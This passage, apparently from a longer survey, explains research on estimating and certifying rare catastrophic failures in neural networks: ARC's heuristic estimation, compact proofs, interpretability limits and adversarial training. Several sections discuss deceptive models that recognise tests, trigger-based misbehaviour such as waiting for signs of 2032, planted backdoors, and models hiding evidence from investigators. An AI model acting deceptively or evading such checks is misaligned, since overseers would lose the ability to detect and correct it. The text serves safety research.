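The conjecture rests on the idea that a large gap between a simple estimate and the true value has a cause. Suppose a simple analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits suggests that it outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. A tester would notice the gap after about 10,000 runs. The difference is too big to be an accident across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so something must produce it. Several gates might reuse the same bits, in which case π can describe the correlation. Or the circuit might depend on only ten bits and happen to return 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. Then π can identify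 the ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination. If it has time for only 512, it can try those and assume that half of the others return 1, which is a little better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC aims to match sampling in general and not to beat it.

ARC expects most of the structure in neural networks to be too complicated for anyone to follow, so the explanation π would be a formal object for a program to use, perhaps as large as the network itself. Nobody could check π by reading it. Most interpretability research, by contrast, looks for partial explanations that people can understand.

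An explanation π is only useful if it can be found, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which a program builds π during training and revises it after every update to the weights. Finding π should take at most a constant factor longer than training. If the two took the same time, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The accuracy requirement in this version averages over training runs with different random seeds as well as over contexts.

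For rare failures, however, the principle guarantees very little. If a network fails with probability p, the variance of the detector's output is about p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and a million runs' worth of computing, an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality, since its squared error of 10⁻¹⁸ is below the limit of 10⁻¹⁵. ARC hopes for more than the principle requires. It thinks a method that could match sampling on every network would be far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks.

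### Random networks

ARC has achieved its aim for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training. The paper gives a method for estimating a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights. Most theory of wide networks, including the large-deviation results, describes what happens over random choices of weights, so a result about a particular network is more useful for safety.

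For networks of width n, they prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run multiplies by n × n matrices, so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU networks, and it requires fairly small errors (ε² no larger than about 1/n²) and a depth that stays fixed as the width grows. The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate could still be poor for occasional networks.

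The algorithm is cumulant propagation with some corrections. The covariance between two neurons' outputs after a ReLU is approximately the covariance of their inputs multiplied by each neuron's probability of being active. For two standard Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.1, this gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, close to the exact value of 0.0258. But using the same approximation for a neuron's variance gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and making the network wider doesn't reduce the error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances exactly and make a similar correction for higher-order cumulants. When they left out this correction and one other, the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

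The researchers tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, measuring the true averages with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) runs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers the advantage was a factor of about 1,000, but with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. In very narrow networks, adding higher-order cumulants could make the estimates worse.

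Operation counts make the method look somewhat faster than it is in practice. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code. A small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, so better programming would probably help.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on rare events. They replaced the last nonlinear step with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3, so that its average output became a probability. They compared the algorithm with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, which allowed N = 5,695 runs. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about two in a million, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs to be that accurate. The algorithm still beat the alternatives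 down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, or about two in 100 million. Below that, it was no better than guessing zero.

Much of the advantage came from the third-order cumulants. When Wu and colleagues estimated only the mean and variance of the final inputs and assumed a Gaussian, the results were clearly worse. Estimating the third cumulant by sampling helped, but propagating it through the network helped more. These results are for a simple event in a network that performs no useful task, and the probabilities aren't yet as low as one in a billion.

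Depth is the main weakness even for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, going from four to 32 layers would multiply the error by 512, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In June 2026, ARC opened a public contest to find better algorithms for deep random networks, starting with eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next round began on 18 June with 32 layers.

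ARC said that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether, but at least one entry did well by running the network on carefully spaced inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), which describes an entry submitted in July, reports an adjusted error score 4.2 times lower than the contest's sampling reference. The method uses the same inputs for every network, so it doesn't use a network's weights to choose them. One entry doesn't refute ARC's expectation, but it suggests that carefully chosen inputs compete better with sampling-free algorithms than random inputs do.

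### Training on the estimate

Engineers could also use these estimates to train networks. In mechanistic training, they would calculate the average loss from the weights instead of estimating it from examples, then adjust the weights to reduce it. Since the calculation consists of smooth formulas, they can compute its gradient in the usual way.

Mechanistic estimates would benefit safety when the loss depends on rare events. Ordinary training can't respond to a failure that never appears in the examples, however large a loss engineers assign to it. A mechanistic estimate could include that failure, and training could then make it rarer. Wu and colleagues think the resulting models would generalise differently from ordinary ones, which might matter most when a change in the inputs makes the failure more common.

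So far they have tried this only on a tiny problem. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers, for 256 steps. Mechanistic training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of arithmetic per step. One possible reason is that errors from random batches tend to cancel out over many steps, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time. That would be a bigger problem for rare failures, because training might move the weights to where the estimate is too low without reducing the true failure rate.

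### Shared computation and impossible values

ARC had already described two basic flaws in working layer by layer. The first is that a summary of one layer doesn't fully capture how the network computed each value. Suppose h is a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and looks random. The first layer of a network takes x and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. But if h is too complicated for the summary to capture the connection between x and h(x), the estimator has to treat the two results as independent coin flips, and it estimates that they agree half of the time.

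This mistake could be dangerous for a rare event, because the estimator would multiply two small probabilities when it should count only one, and so underestimate the event's probability. To detect that the two layers perform the same calculation, a better estimator would have to analyze the whole network together.

Modelling all the layers together leads to the second flaw. Only some combinations of internal values can occur, because each combination must come from some input. A network might contain a check that outputs 1 only for combinations that no input can produce, so it never outputs 1. If the estimator's model gives these impossible combinations some probability, it will predict that the check sometimes outputs 1, and its estimate could be badly wrong.

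Excluding every impossible combination doesn't solve the problem either. The model would then describe exactly what the network does on some distribution of inputs, so it could report a positive failure rate only if a failing input exists. ARC gives the example of functions with N possible inputs, where half the functions always return 0 and the other half return 1 on a single input, but no fast method can tell which kind a given function is. A sensible estimate of the average is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to possible combinations would have to answer zero in most cases, because a positive answer would show that the special input exists. A tester who failed to find that input would also report zero.

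ARC tentatively proposes tracking statistics such as averages and correlations without requiring that any real distribution have exactly those statistics. Cumulant propagation already does something like this, but it still works layer by layer, so it could miss a calculation repeated in different layers. This hardly matters in a wide random network, since two layers with independent random weights are very unlikely to compute the same complicated function, but training could easily produce such repetition. ARC also expects random recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, to be much harder to analyze than ordinary random networks.

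### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants are the important ones, but training can make particular high-order ones matter. For example, a unit that responds only when six features are present together might depend on a sixth-order statistic, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 370 billion sets of six. An estimator can't track them all, so it needs advice about which to track. ARC hopes to start from the random network and update this advice after each training step, much as a proof by induction gets from one case to the next. One idea is to treat the weights as partly structured, because training selected them, and partly random.

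ARC has worked on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The explanation supplies the coefficients of a polynomial that describes the network's behaviour, and ARC's method then calculates the cumulants of the output by summing an infinite series. In 2025 ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

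Work on tiny trained networks shows how early this research is. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of which read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The smallest that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and reads two numbers. To calculate how often it fails, ARC divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In four of them, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the model compares the numbers using almost equal weights, with a mismatch of about one part in 2¹¹. It is wrong only in the thin slivers that this mismatch creates, which make up about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of all cases, or one in 13,000. The calculation took a handful of operations, while measuring the rate by testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

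The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach soon becomes impractical. A model with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy has enough approximate symmetries for ARC to roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC has no estimate that does this for a model with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and has 95.3% accuracy. It could explain only five of that model's 16 neurons as tracking the largest number so far, or the largest apart from a particular one, and most of the others have many more connections. ARC says matching sampling on this model, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be a major research breakthrough.

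The contest's organisers also consider the problem difficult. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote in reply to a comment on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks in the sense it wants.

### An average that includes the tail

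Heuristic estimation still predicts an average, but ARC averages the detector's output, so rare failures affect the result even when the network's typical behaviour is safe. ARC also wants to calculate this average for the specific network that engineers plan to release.

But the result is an estimate, not an upper limit. If the explanation leaves out a common cause, the estimator can return 10⁻¹⁸ when the true value is 10⁻⁸, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify its explanation. ARC argues that a proof that the method works on average over training runs would already cover the explanations. No such proof exists for trained networks. As far as anyone knows, accurate estimates of this kind are computationally infeasible in general, and ARC aims only for estimates that use all the information the training process used.

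The estimator would also need a suitable event to estimate, and Christiano suggests the event that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. He expects its probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even if the estimator has no concept of trying. He concedes that this fails if the model could hide the evidence from investigators. Another reader objected that no fact inside a network determines what people wanted from it, so an explanation of the network can't by itself identify harmful behaviour. This is a fair criticism of any plan to find misalignment in the weights alone, but it matters less if people can define some disasters clearly enough to build a detector for them.

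Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely correct, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists usually assume. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so engineers could use gradient descent for both. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake human researchers at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

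## Proofs from mechanisms and the limits of inspection

A failure rate calculated from a network's structure can be far too low if the calculation leaves out a common cause, but a proof can't contain this error. Engineers could in principle prove how a network behaves by running it on every possible input, but there are far too many possible prompts to try, even at a length of 20 tokens. Someone who understands how the network works might be able to prove the same thing with much less computation by dealing with many inputs at once.

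### Shorter proofs for a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of proof on 151 small one-layer transformers, which they had trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers differ only in their random seeds. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could also test every one, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

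They first worked out how one of the networks finds the largest number. Its attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, divides its attention among the input numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 12, 50, 49 and 7, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. The layer then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares, so 50 gets the highest score. Measurements on the other networks agreed with this account.

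Every theorem they prove has the form

E[network names the largest number] ≥ b,

where the average gives every input equal weight. Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never returns more than the true accuracy of any network with this design. The other is a record of carrying out the calculation on one network's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

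The first shortcut uses the fact that attention shares add up to 1, so the layer's output is a weighted average. If the network gets the answer right with each smaller number as the only distraction, it also gets it right with a mixture of them. The researchers therefore only have to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence (where the network gives its answer), and one other. The second shortcut groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the network copies the most harmful one. If the network still gets the answer right, the researchers can count every input in the group as correct. Otherwise, they have to count them all as wrong.

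| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one correction | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many values are still needed to describe the network's behaviour after using everything the proof assumes about its structure. Trying every input assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion values. Proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter. The researchers couldn't shorten the copying step much, and they also didn't fully understand it.

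The correction in the last row shows how understanding can improve a bound without making the proof longer. Suppose the network's margin of safety is the sum of 10 + y and 10 − y, where y can be anything from −8 to 8. Minimizing each part separately gives a bound of 2 + 2 = 4, but the margin is always 20 because the two y terms cancel. Gross and colleagues use a similar rearrangement to keep shared variables together. They also found that, for proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be better for networks that fitted their explanation more closely.

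### The unexplained remainder

Gross and colleagues have to assume the worst about anything they can't explain. The attention scores mostly follow a single pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, and replacing the scores with that pattern causes little error. But the scores are the product of several smaller matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately to save computation, they had to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

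The gap between the typical and worst-case total error grows with the number of errors. If a thousand errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, it is 10. A network with a margin of 1 would almost always be right, but nobody could prove it without showing that the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do.

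ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes from this work, which ARC had funded, that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof must cover every way in which parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour. Proving that something lacks structure is hard in mathematics too, where each digit is expected to make up a tenth of the decimals of π but nobody has proved it. For the same small transformers, ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation that approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but they could be wrong in either direction.

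### Later proofs

The transformers in the first study had no ReLU layers, which are much harder to simplify. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers knew what the ReLU layer took in and put out, but could confirm it only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve:

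∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ from −π to π.

Here c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the network gives the correct sum the highest score. The researchers could use the width of the rectangles to bound the difference between the neurons' total and the integral, in time proportional to the number of weights. They aimed only for a bound smaller than the integral itself.

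A proof can also test an explanation. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of how small networks combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third and tried to turn it into a proof. For each input, they calculated how far the right answer leads in an idealised version of the network, then bounded how much the real network could differ from the ideal one. This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and was three times faster than trying every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations by how tight a bound they support and how short the proof is.

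Nobody has produced a compact proof for a large language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one might build such a proof from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary of features that covers several layers. The proof would treat each feature separately and add an error term for features that affect the same neurons. This error term is another unexplained remainder, and the proof would work only if it stayed small.

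### From average accuracy to rare failures

All the guarantees for small transformers and permutation networks concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. The proof doesn't limit how bad a wrong answer can be.

In principle, the method could handle rare failures. Gross and colleagues point out that their theorem works for any score that someone can define precisely, so a catastrophe detector C could take the place of accuracy. The researchers would then need to prove

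E[C(M(x))] ≤ 10⁻⁹.

The new proof would have to include the detector in the system it explains, and it would need a mathematical description of the inputs. It could also use almost no approximation. The 95.3% proof leaves about 47 million of every billion inputs uncovered, while the new proof could leave only one. Its simplifications would have to hold on strange inputs as well as common ones, so explaining why the network is usually right would not be enough.

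A proof that a network is correct on every input in a set would be a worst-case guarantee, and it would still hold if the inputs shifted within that set. For a network with only 16.8 million possible inputs, proving a failure rate below one in a billion would mean proving that it never fails. Nobody can prove that for most of these small transformers, because they do fail on some inputs.

### Finding one mechanism doesn't rule out another

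Most interpretability research doesn't aim for proofs. Researchers look for features, patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, and for circuits, parts of a network that together carry out a task. They describe these in words and test the descriptions with experiments. Simon and colleagues call the field "largely a qualitative science".

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example that shows why a correct explanation can be incomplete. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six units:

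- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". Combining all six units with ⊕ always gives x₂, because the last five cancel. A researcher who found v₁ could check that it reproduces the network's output on every input. But v₂ and v₄ together also reproduce it, since x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, and the researcher could not have found them by studying v₁.

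ARC describes the same problem in an image classifier. One unit detects curves and feeds a later unit that also detects curves, which suggests that the first makes the second respond. To prove this, researchers would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector", another unit that cancels the signal. In practice, they assume that no such unit exists unless somebody finds one. That is sensible for typical images, because experiments would reveal a unit that usually cancelled the signal, but they would miss one that did so on one image in a billion.

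Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits in small image classifiers. The usual method for finding a circuit removes parts of the network one by one and keeps each removal if the output barely changes on sampled images. They used automated verification to check whether the remaining circuit also matched the full network on every slightly altered version of those images. It did in 46.5% of cases on one collection of photographs and in 9.5% on the collection where the method did worst. When they used the verifier during the search, the circuits matched in every case and were only slightly larger (19 filters instead of 16 for the photographs). But the search took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and the guarantee covers only small changes to chosen images.

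### Features that a dictionary leaves out

For language models, many researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training minimises

E[‖h − ĥ‖²] + penalty for active features,

where h is the real activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

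Because this loss is an average, a feature that matters only in rare failures barely reduces it. Suppose a common feature is active on one token in a thousand and reduces the error by 1 unit each time, while a feature for a rare failure is active on one token in a billion and reduces the error by 100 units. The common feature reduces the average error per token by 0.001 units and the rare one by 0.0000001, so a dictionary with limited space will include the common feature instead. Even in a billion tokens of training text, the rare feature would be active only about once. The Alignment Research Center proposes calculating the loss mathematically over a distribution that includes catastrophic inputs, instead of measuring it on text. Training could then respond to events that no sample contains, but the loss would still be an average and could still favour features that describe typical inputs.

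Even the features a dictionary does contain can mislead a safety auditor. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe a sentence about growing a dangerous culture. Its most active features suggest a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they suggest workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. They measured this effect on five families of language models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change to the text. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left an average of about 11 of the 20 in place across layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence left fewer than five. Most of the other dictionaries were more stable. Part of the instability comes from the model itself, because replacing one word also changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

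Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the dictionary's output could differ from GPT-2's real activations for every point in a set around each sentence. Retraining the dictionary to reduce this difference cut the proven limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in place. They have to treat each layer separately, because the sets aren't yet large enough to join into a proof about the whole model. They also warn that a dictionary can rebuild the activations accurately and still have no feature for something unsafe. Other researchers have found that two dictionaries trained on the same model and data learn different features, so a single dictionary is unlikely to contain all of the model's features.

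### A test for completeness

ARC has proposed a method called surprise accounting to judge whether an explanation leaves something out. Researchers add up how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behaviour remains once they accept it, both in bits. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up heads, one for each possible combination of inputs.

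The circuit's last gate is an OR, which would output TRUE three times out of four if its inputs were random. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, for a total of 107. But the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the OR always outputs TRUE. This explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Researchers could stop looking for a better explanation when the two match, but this only helps with a behaviour they have already noticed. If they are explaining why a network answers a million test questions correctly, a mechanism that acts once in a billion questions adds nothing to the surprise.

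### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

Defenders of interpretability reply that it can be useful without being complete. If researchers found a mechanism that detects testing and changes the model's behavior when it detects none, they would have good reason not to release the model. Failing to find such a mechanism would be weak evidence of safety, though stronger if the researchers had previously found mechanisms that colleagues had hidden in other models. Defenders can also argue that the mechanism behind a deliberate failure should be active on ordinary inputs, even if the failure itself is rare.

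That last argument works better for some systems than others. A model that constantly weighs whether to misbehave would show signs of it on ordinary text. The hypothetical model that waits for signs of the year 2032 also checks every input, but its detectors might not activate until those signs appear. In that case, a dictionary trained on present-day text would have no activations from which to learn them.

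Researchers also disagree about what interpretability should aim for. Ambitious researchers want a nearly complete account of how a network works. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the field can succeed only if a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. ARC also wants complete explanations, but doesn't expect people to be able to read them. Pragmatic researchers choose a specific task, such as detecting whether a model is lying, and ask whether looking inside the model works better than simpler methods. Their progress is easier to measure, but it is limited to problems somebody has already thought of, and they don't expect it to lead to a guarantee.

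### Complete understanding without an answer

Even a complete explanation may not reveal whether a network can fail. Take the formula that the Alignment Research Center uses to illustrate the presumption of independence. Its first clause is (x₁ or not x₃ or x₄), where each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false. A ReLU neuron that computes

max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₄)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each clause, a final neuron can subtract their sum from 1 and apply another ReLU, so that it outputs 1 only when every clause is true. Suppose the network behaves catastrophically when that happens.

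Anyone can read the formula from the weights, so the mechanism is fully visible. But finding out whether the network can ever fail means deciding whether the formula has a solution, a problem called 3-SAT. With five variables there are only 32 combinations, but with 1,000 there are about 10³⁰¹, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every such formula quickly. Deciding whether any input triggers a given behaviour in a neural network is therefore NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems that people believe to be intractable. Even approximating the share of inputs that cause failure is hard.

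Like the Littlestone dimension, these results describe the hardest cases. Programs routinely solve some formulas with many thousands of variables, and ordinary training may never produce a network that contains a hard one. But someone could hide a failure on purpose. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in some kinds of network so that no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one.

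### Knowing as much as the training process

The Alignment Research Center argues that safety doesn't require an accurate estimate for every network. It considers a network that fails only on inputs that satisfy a logical formula F. If F is chosen at random with C clauses of three variables each, the average fraction of inputs that satisfy it is exactly (7/8)^C, or about 10⁻²⁹ for 500 clauses. This estimate may be wrong for a particular F, since many formulas have no solutions, but it is reasonable for someone who knows only that F is random.

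If training selected F because it has many solutions, the same estimate would be very inaccurate. But then training must have had access to the information that makes F special. The Center takes this as proof that a process using no more compute than training can have that information too. It therefore plans to build explanations alongside training, so that estimates based on them would use as much information as the training that produced the danger.

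This argument shows that the information exists, but not that anyone can use it without a lot of computation. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples, without calculating how the change affects the network's behaviour on other inputs. A complete record of training would contain everything that determined the final weights, but working out the failure rate from it could still be much harder than training was. Cumulant propagation avoids this problem only for random networks, where there is no selection to track.

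Another weakness is that a trainer can plant a failure deliberately. Suppose the trainer picks a combination of 100 true-or-false values, then writes 500 random clauses that this combination satisfies. Random inputs will still almost never trigger the failure, so a tiny estimate for random inputs is correct. But the trainer knows a solution and can send it at any time. The estimate is then wrong for the inputs the network will meet, and correcting it requires knowing what the trainer knows. Watching the training process might reveal the solution if it was used in training, but not if the trainer wrote the finished formula directly into the weights.

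The Center can use a less accurate estimate if it only needs to tell a deceptive model from a benign one. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests should occasionally miss one and misbehave. If that happens once in 10¹² tests, and a benign model would misbehave by accident once in 10⁴⁰, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a billion and still distinguish them. But if the catastrophe detector wrongly flags a benign model's harmless actions once in a billion tests, both models will seem to fail about equally often.

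The comparison also fails for a deceptive model that misbehaves only on an input its testers can't construct. The Center's example is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will solve one day. Testers would never trigger the misbehavior by accident.

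## Training and certifying a network against its worst inputs

Engineers who find an input that makes a network fail can train the network to handle it. This changes the network's behaviour rather than only predicting it. Training with a perfect search for bad inputs would give a worst-case guarantee, but no search is perfect, so some researchers use mathematical proof instead. Proof works well for small networks and narrowly defined failures.

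### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training adds an attacker, who may alter each input x by some change δ from an allowed set S before the network receives it:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)].

The maximum inside the brackets is a worst case, but the E outside is still an average over inputs. For images, S usually contains every perturbation that changes each number in the image by at most ε.

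Small changes can matter a lot because an attacker can coordinate them. An image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier adds them up with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness levels). An attacker who moves every number by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by 0.96, while changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by about 0.017. Tests with random noise would make this classifier look about 55 times more stable than it is against an attacker.

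In a real network, the harmful direction varies from point to point in input space. Engineers usually approximate the worst perturbation δ by projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that raise the loss and moves δ back into the allowed set S whenever it leaves. They then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered input.

The search finds a bad δ but not necessarily the worst one, so the measured loss is a lower bound on the true worst loss. Training can also reduce the measured loss by flattening the gradients that the attack follows, without removing the inputs on which the network fails.

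Protection against one set of changes is weak evidence of protection against others. In the image example, an attacker who uses the whole budget moves the image a distance of 1.74 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Changing ten of the numbers by 0.5 each moves it a shorter distance, 1.58, but those changes lie far outside S, so the training never covered them.

### A text filter that should never miss an injury

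Language has no obvious S, because any text can be an input. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, let their attackers write whatever they liked. In their system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. The "catastrophe" was a continuation that introduced an injury to a character. A classifier with 304 million parameters rejected continuations it scored as injurious, and a failure was an injury that it let through.

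They assumed, as the Alignment Research Center does for its engineering assistant, that people can recognise a catastrophe when they examine it but can't examine everything. Labellers might check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions a system produces in use.

After training a baseline classifier on labelled stories, the researchers attacked it in three rounds and retrained it each time. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested substitutes. Every classifier trained on the same number of examples, so the differences came from the kind of example. These are the average times contractors needed to find a new failure:

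| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training on the earlier attacks also made the later kind of attack harder. The remaining failures seemed milder too, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier using different tricks from the contractors', they found more blatant failures, including passages with direct injuries.

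On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Each of the four classifiers, including the one with no adversarial training, missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages among 100,033 new ones. Most of this reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifiers rejected anything they scored above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless passages. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues say future work needs to test whether a strict threshold would reduce quality as little in more open-ended tasks.

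Doubling the time attackers need to find a failure is useful but far from a guarantee. If engineers could double it twelve more times, finding a failure would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year, but a thousand people searching at once would still find one about every two hours. Similar arithmetic applies to computer searches. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, an attacker with a thousand times the developers' resources will find about ten failures that the developers missed.

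Later work gives little reason to expect test results from one model to hold for the next. Chang and colleagues found in 2026 that the most effective jailbreak template often differed between models that varied only in their pretraining run, so developers have to repeat the search for every new model. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted better ways to measure very low failure rates, since the difference between two misses and three is hard to distinguish from chance. They suggested multilevel splitting, which Parulekar and Liu have since tried on small language models.

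### Letting the attacker cheat

Some inputs that would make a network fail are too hard for any red team to write, such as the convincing document from 2032 in Hilton's example. Relaxed adversarial training makes the attacker's task easier by not requiring a real input. For example, the attacker might change the network's internal values directly.

Suppose a unit inside the network detects signs of 2032, its value stays between 0 and 0.1 on ordinary text, and the network misbehaves when the value passes 1. An attacker who may raise any internal value by 1 can trigger the misbehaviour without writing a document that contains those signs, and engineers can then train the network to behave well even when the unit is active. An attacker limited to 0.5 would not find the misbehaviour. If the limit is too high, the attacker can make almost any network fail by creating internal states that no input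 could produce, and training against those states may damage useful abilities for no benefit.

The Alignment Research Center expects its methods for estimating catastrophe probabilities to serve as relaxations of this kind. In the simplest version, a red team chooses the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution of inputs to make the estimated probability of catastrophe as high as possible, and engineers then train the network to lower it. The red team only needs to find a broad region of inputs that seems to include some failures, not a specific failing input. But the estimate has to be sensitive to the tail of the distribution. For the earlier two-neuron network, the Gaussian method gave a probability about 320 times too low, and training against an estimate like that could leave the real failures in place.

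### Training on the worst fraction

Engineers can also keep ordinary inputs and change what they average. Instead of the mean loss, they minimise the mean of the worst fraction a of the losses, known as the conditional value at risk:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(ℓ − t, 0)]/a }.

With a = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as a approaches zero it approaches the largest loss. With a = 0.01 and a million examples, it is the mean of the 10,000 highest losses, and the best t separates those losses from the rest.

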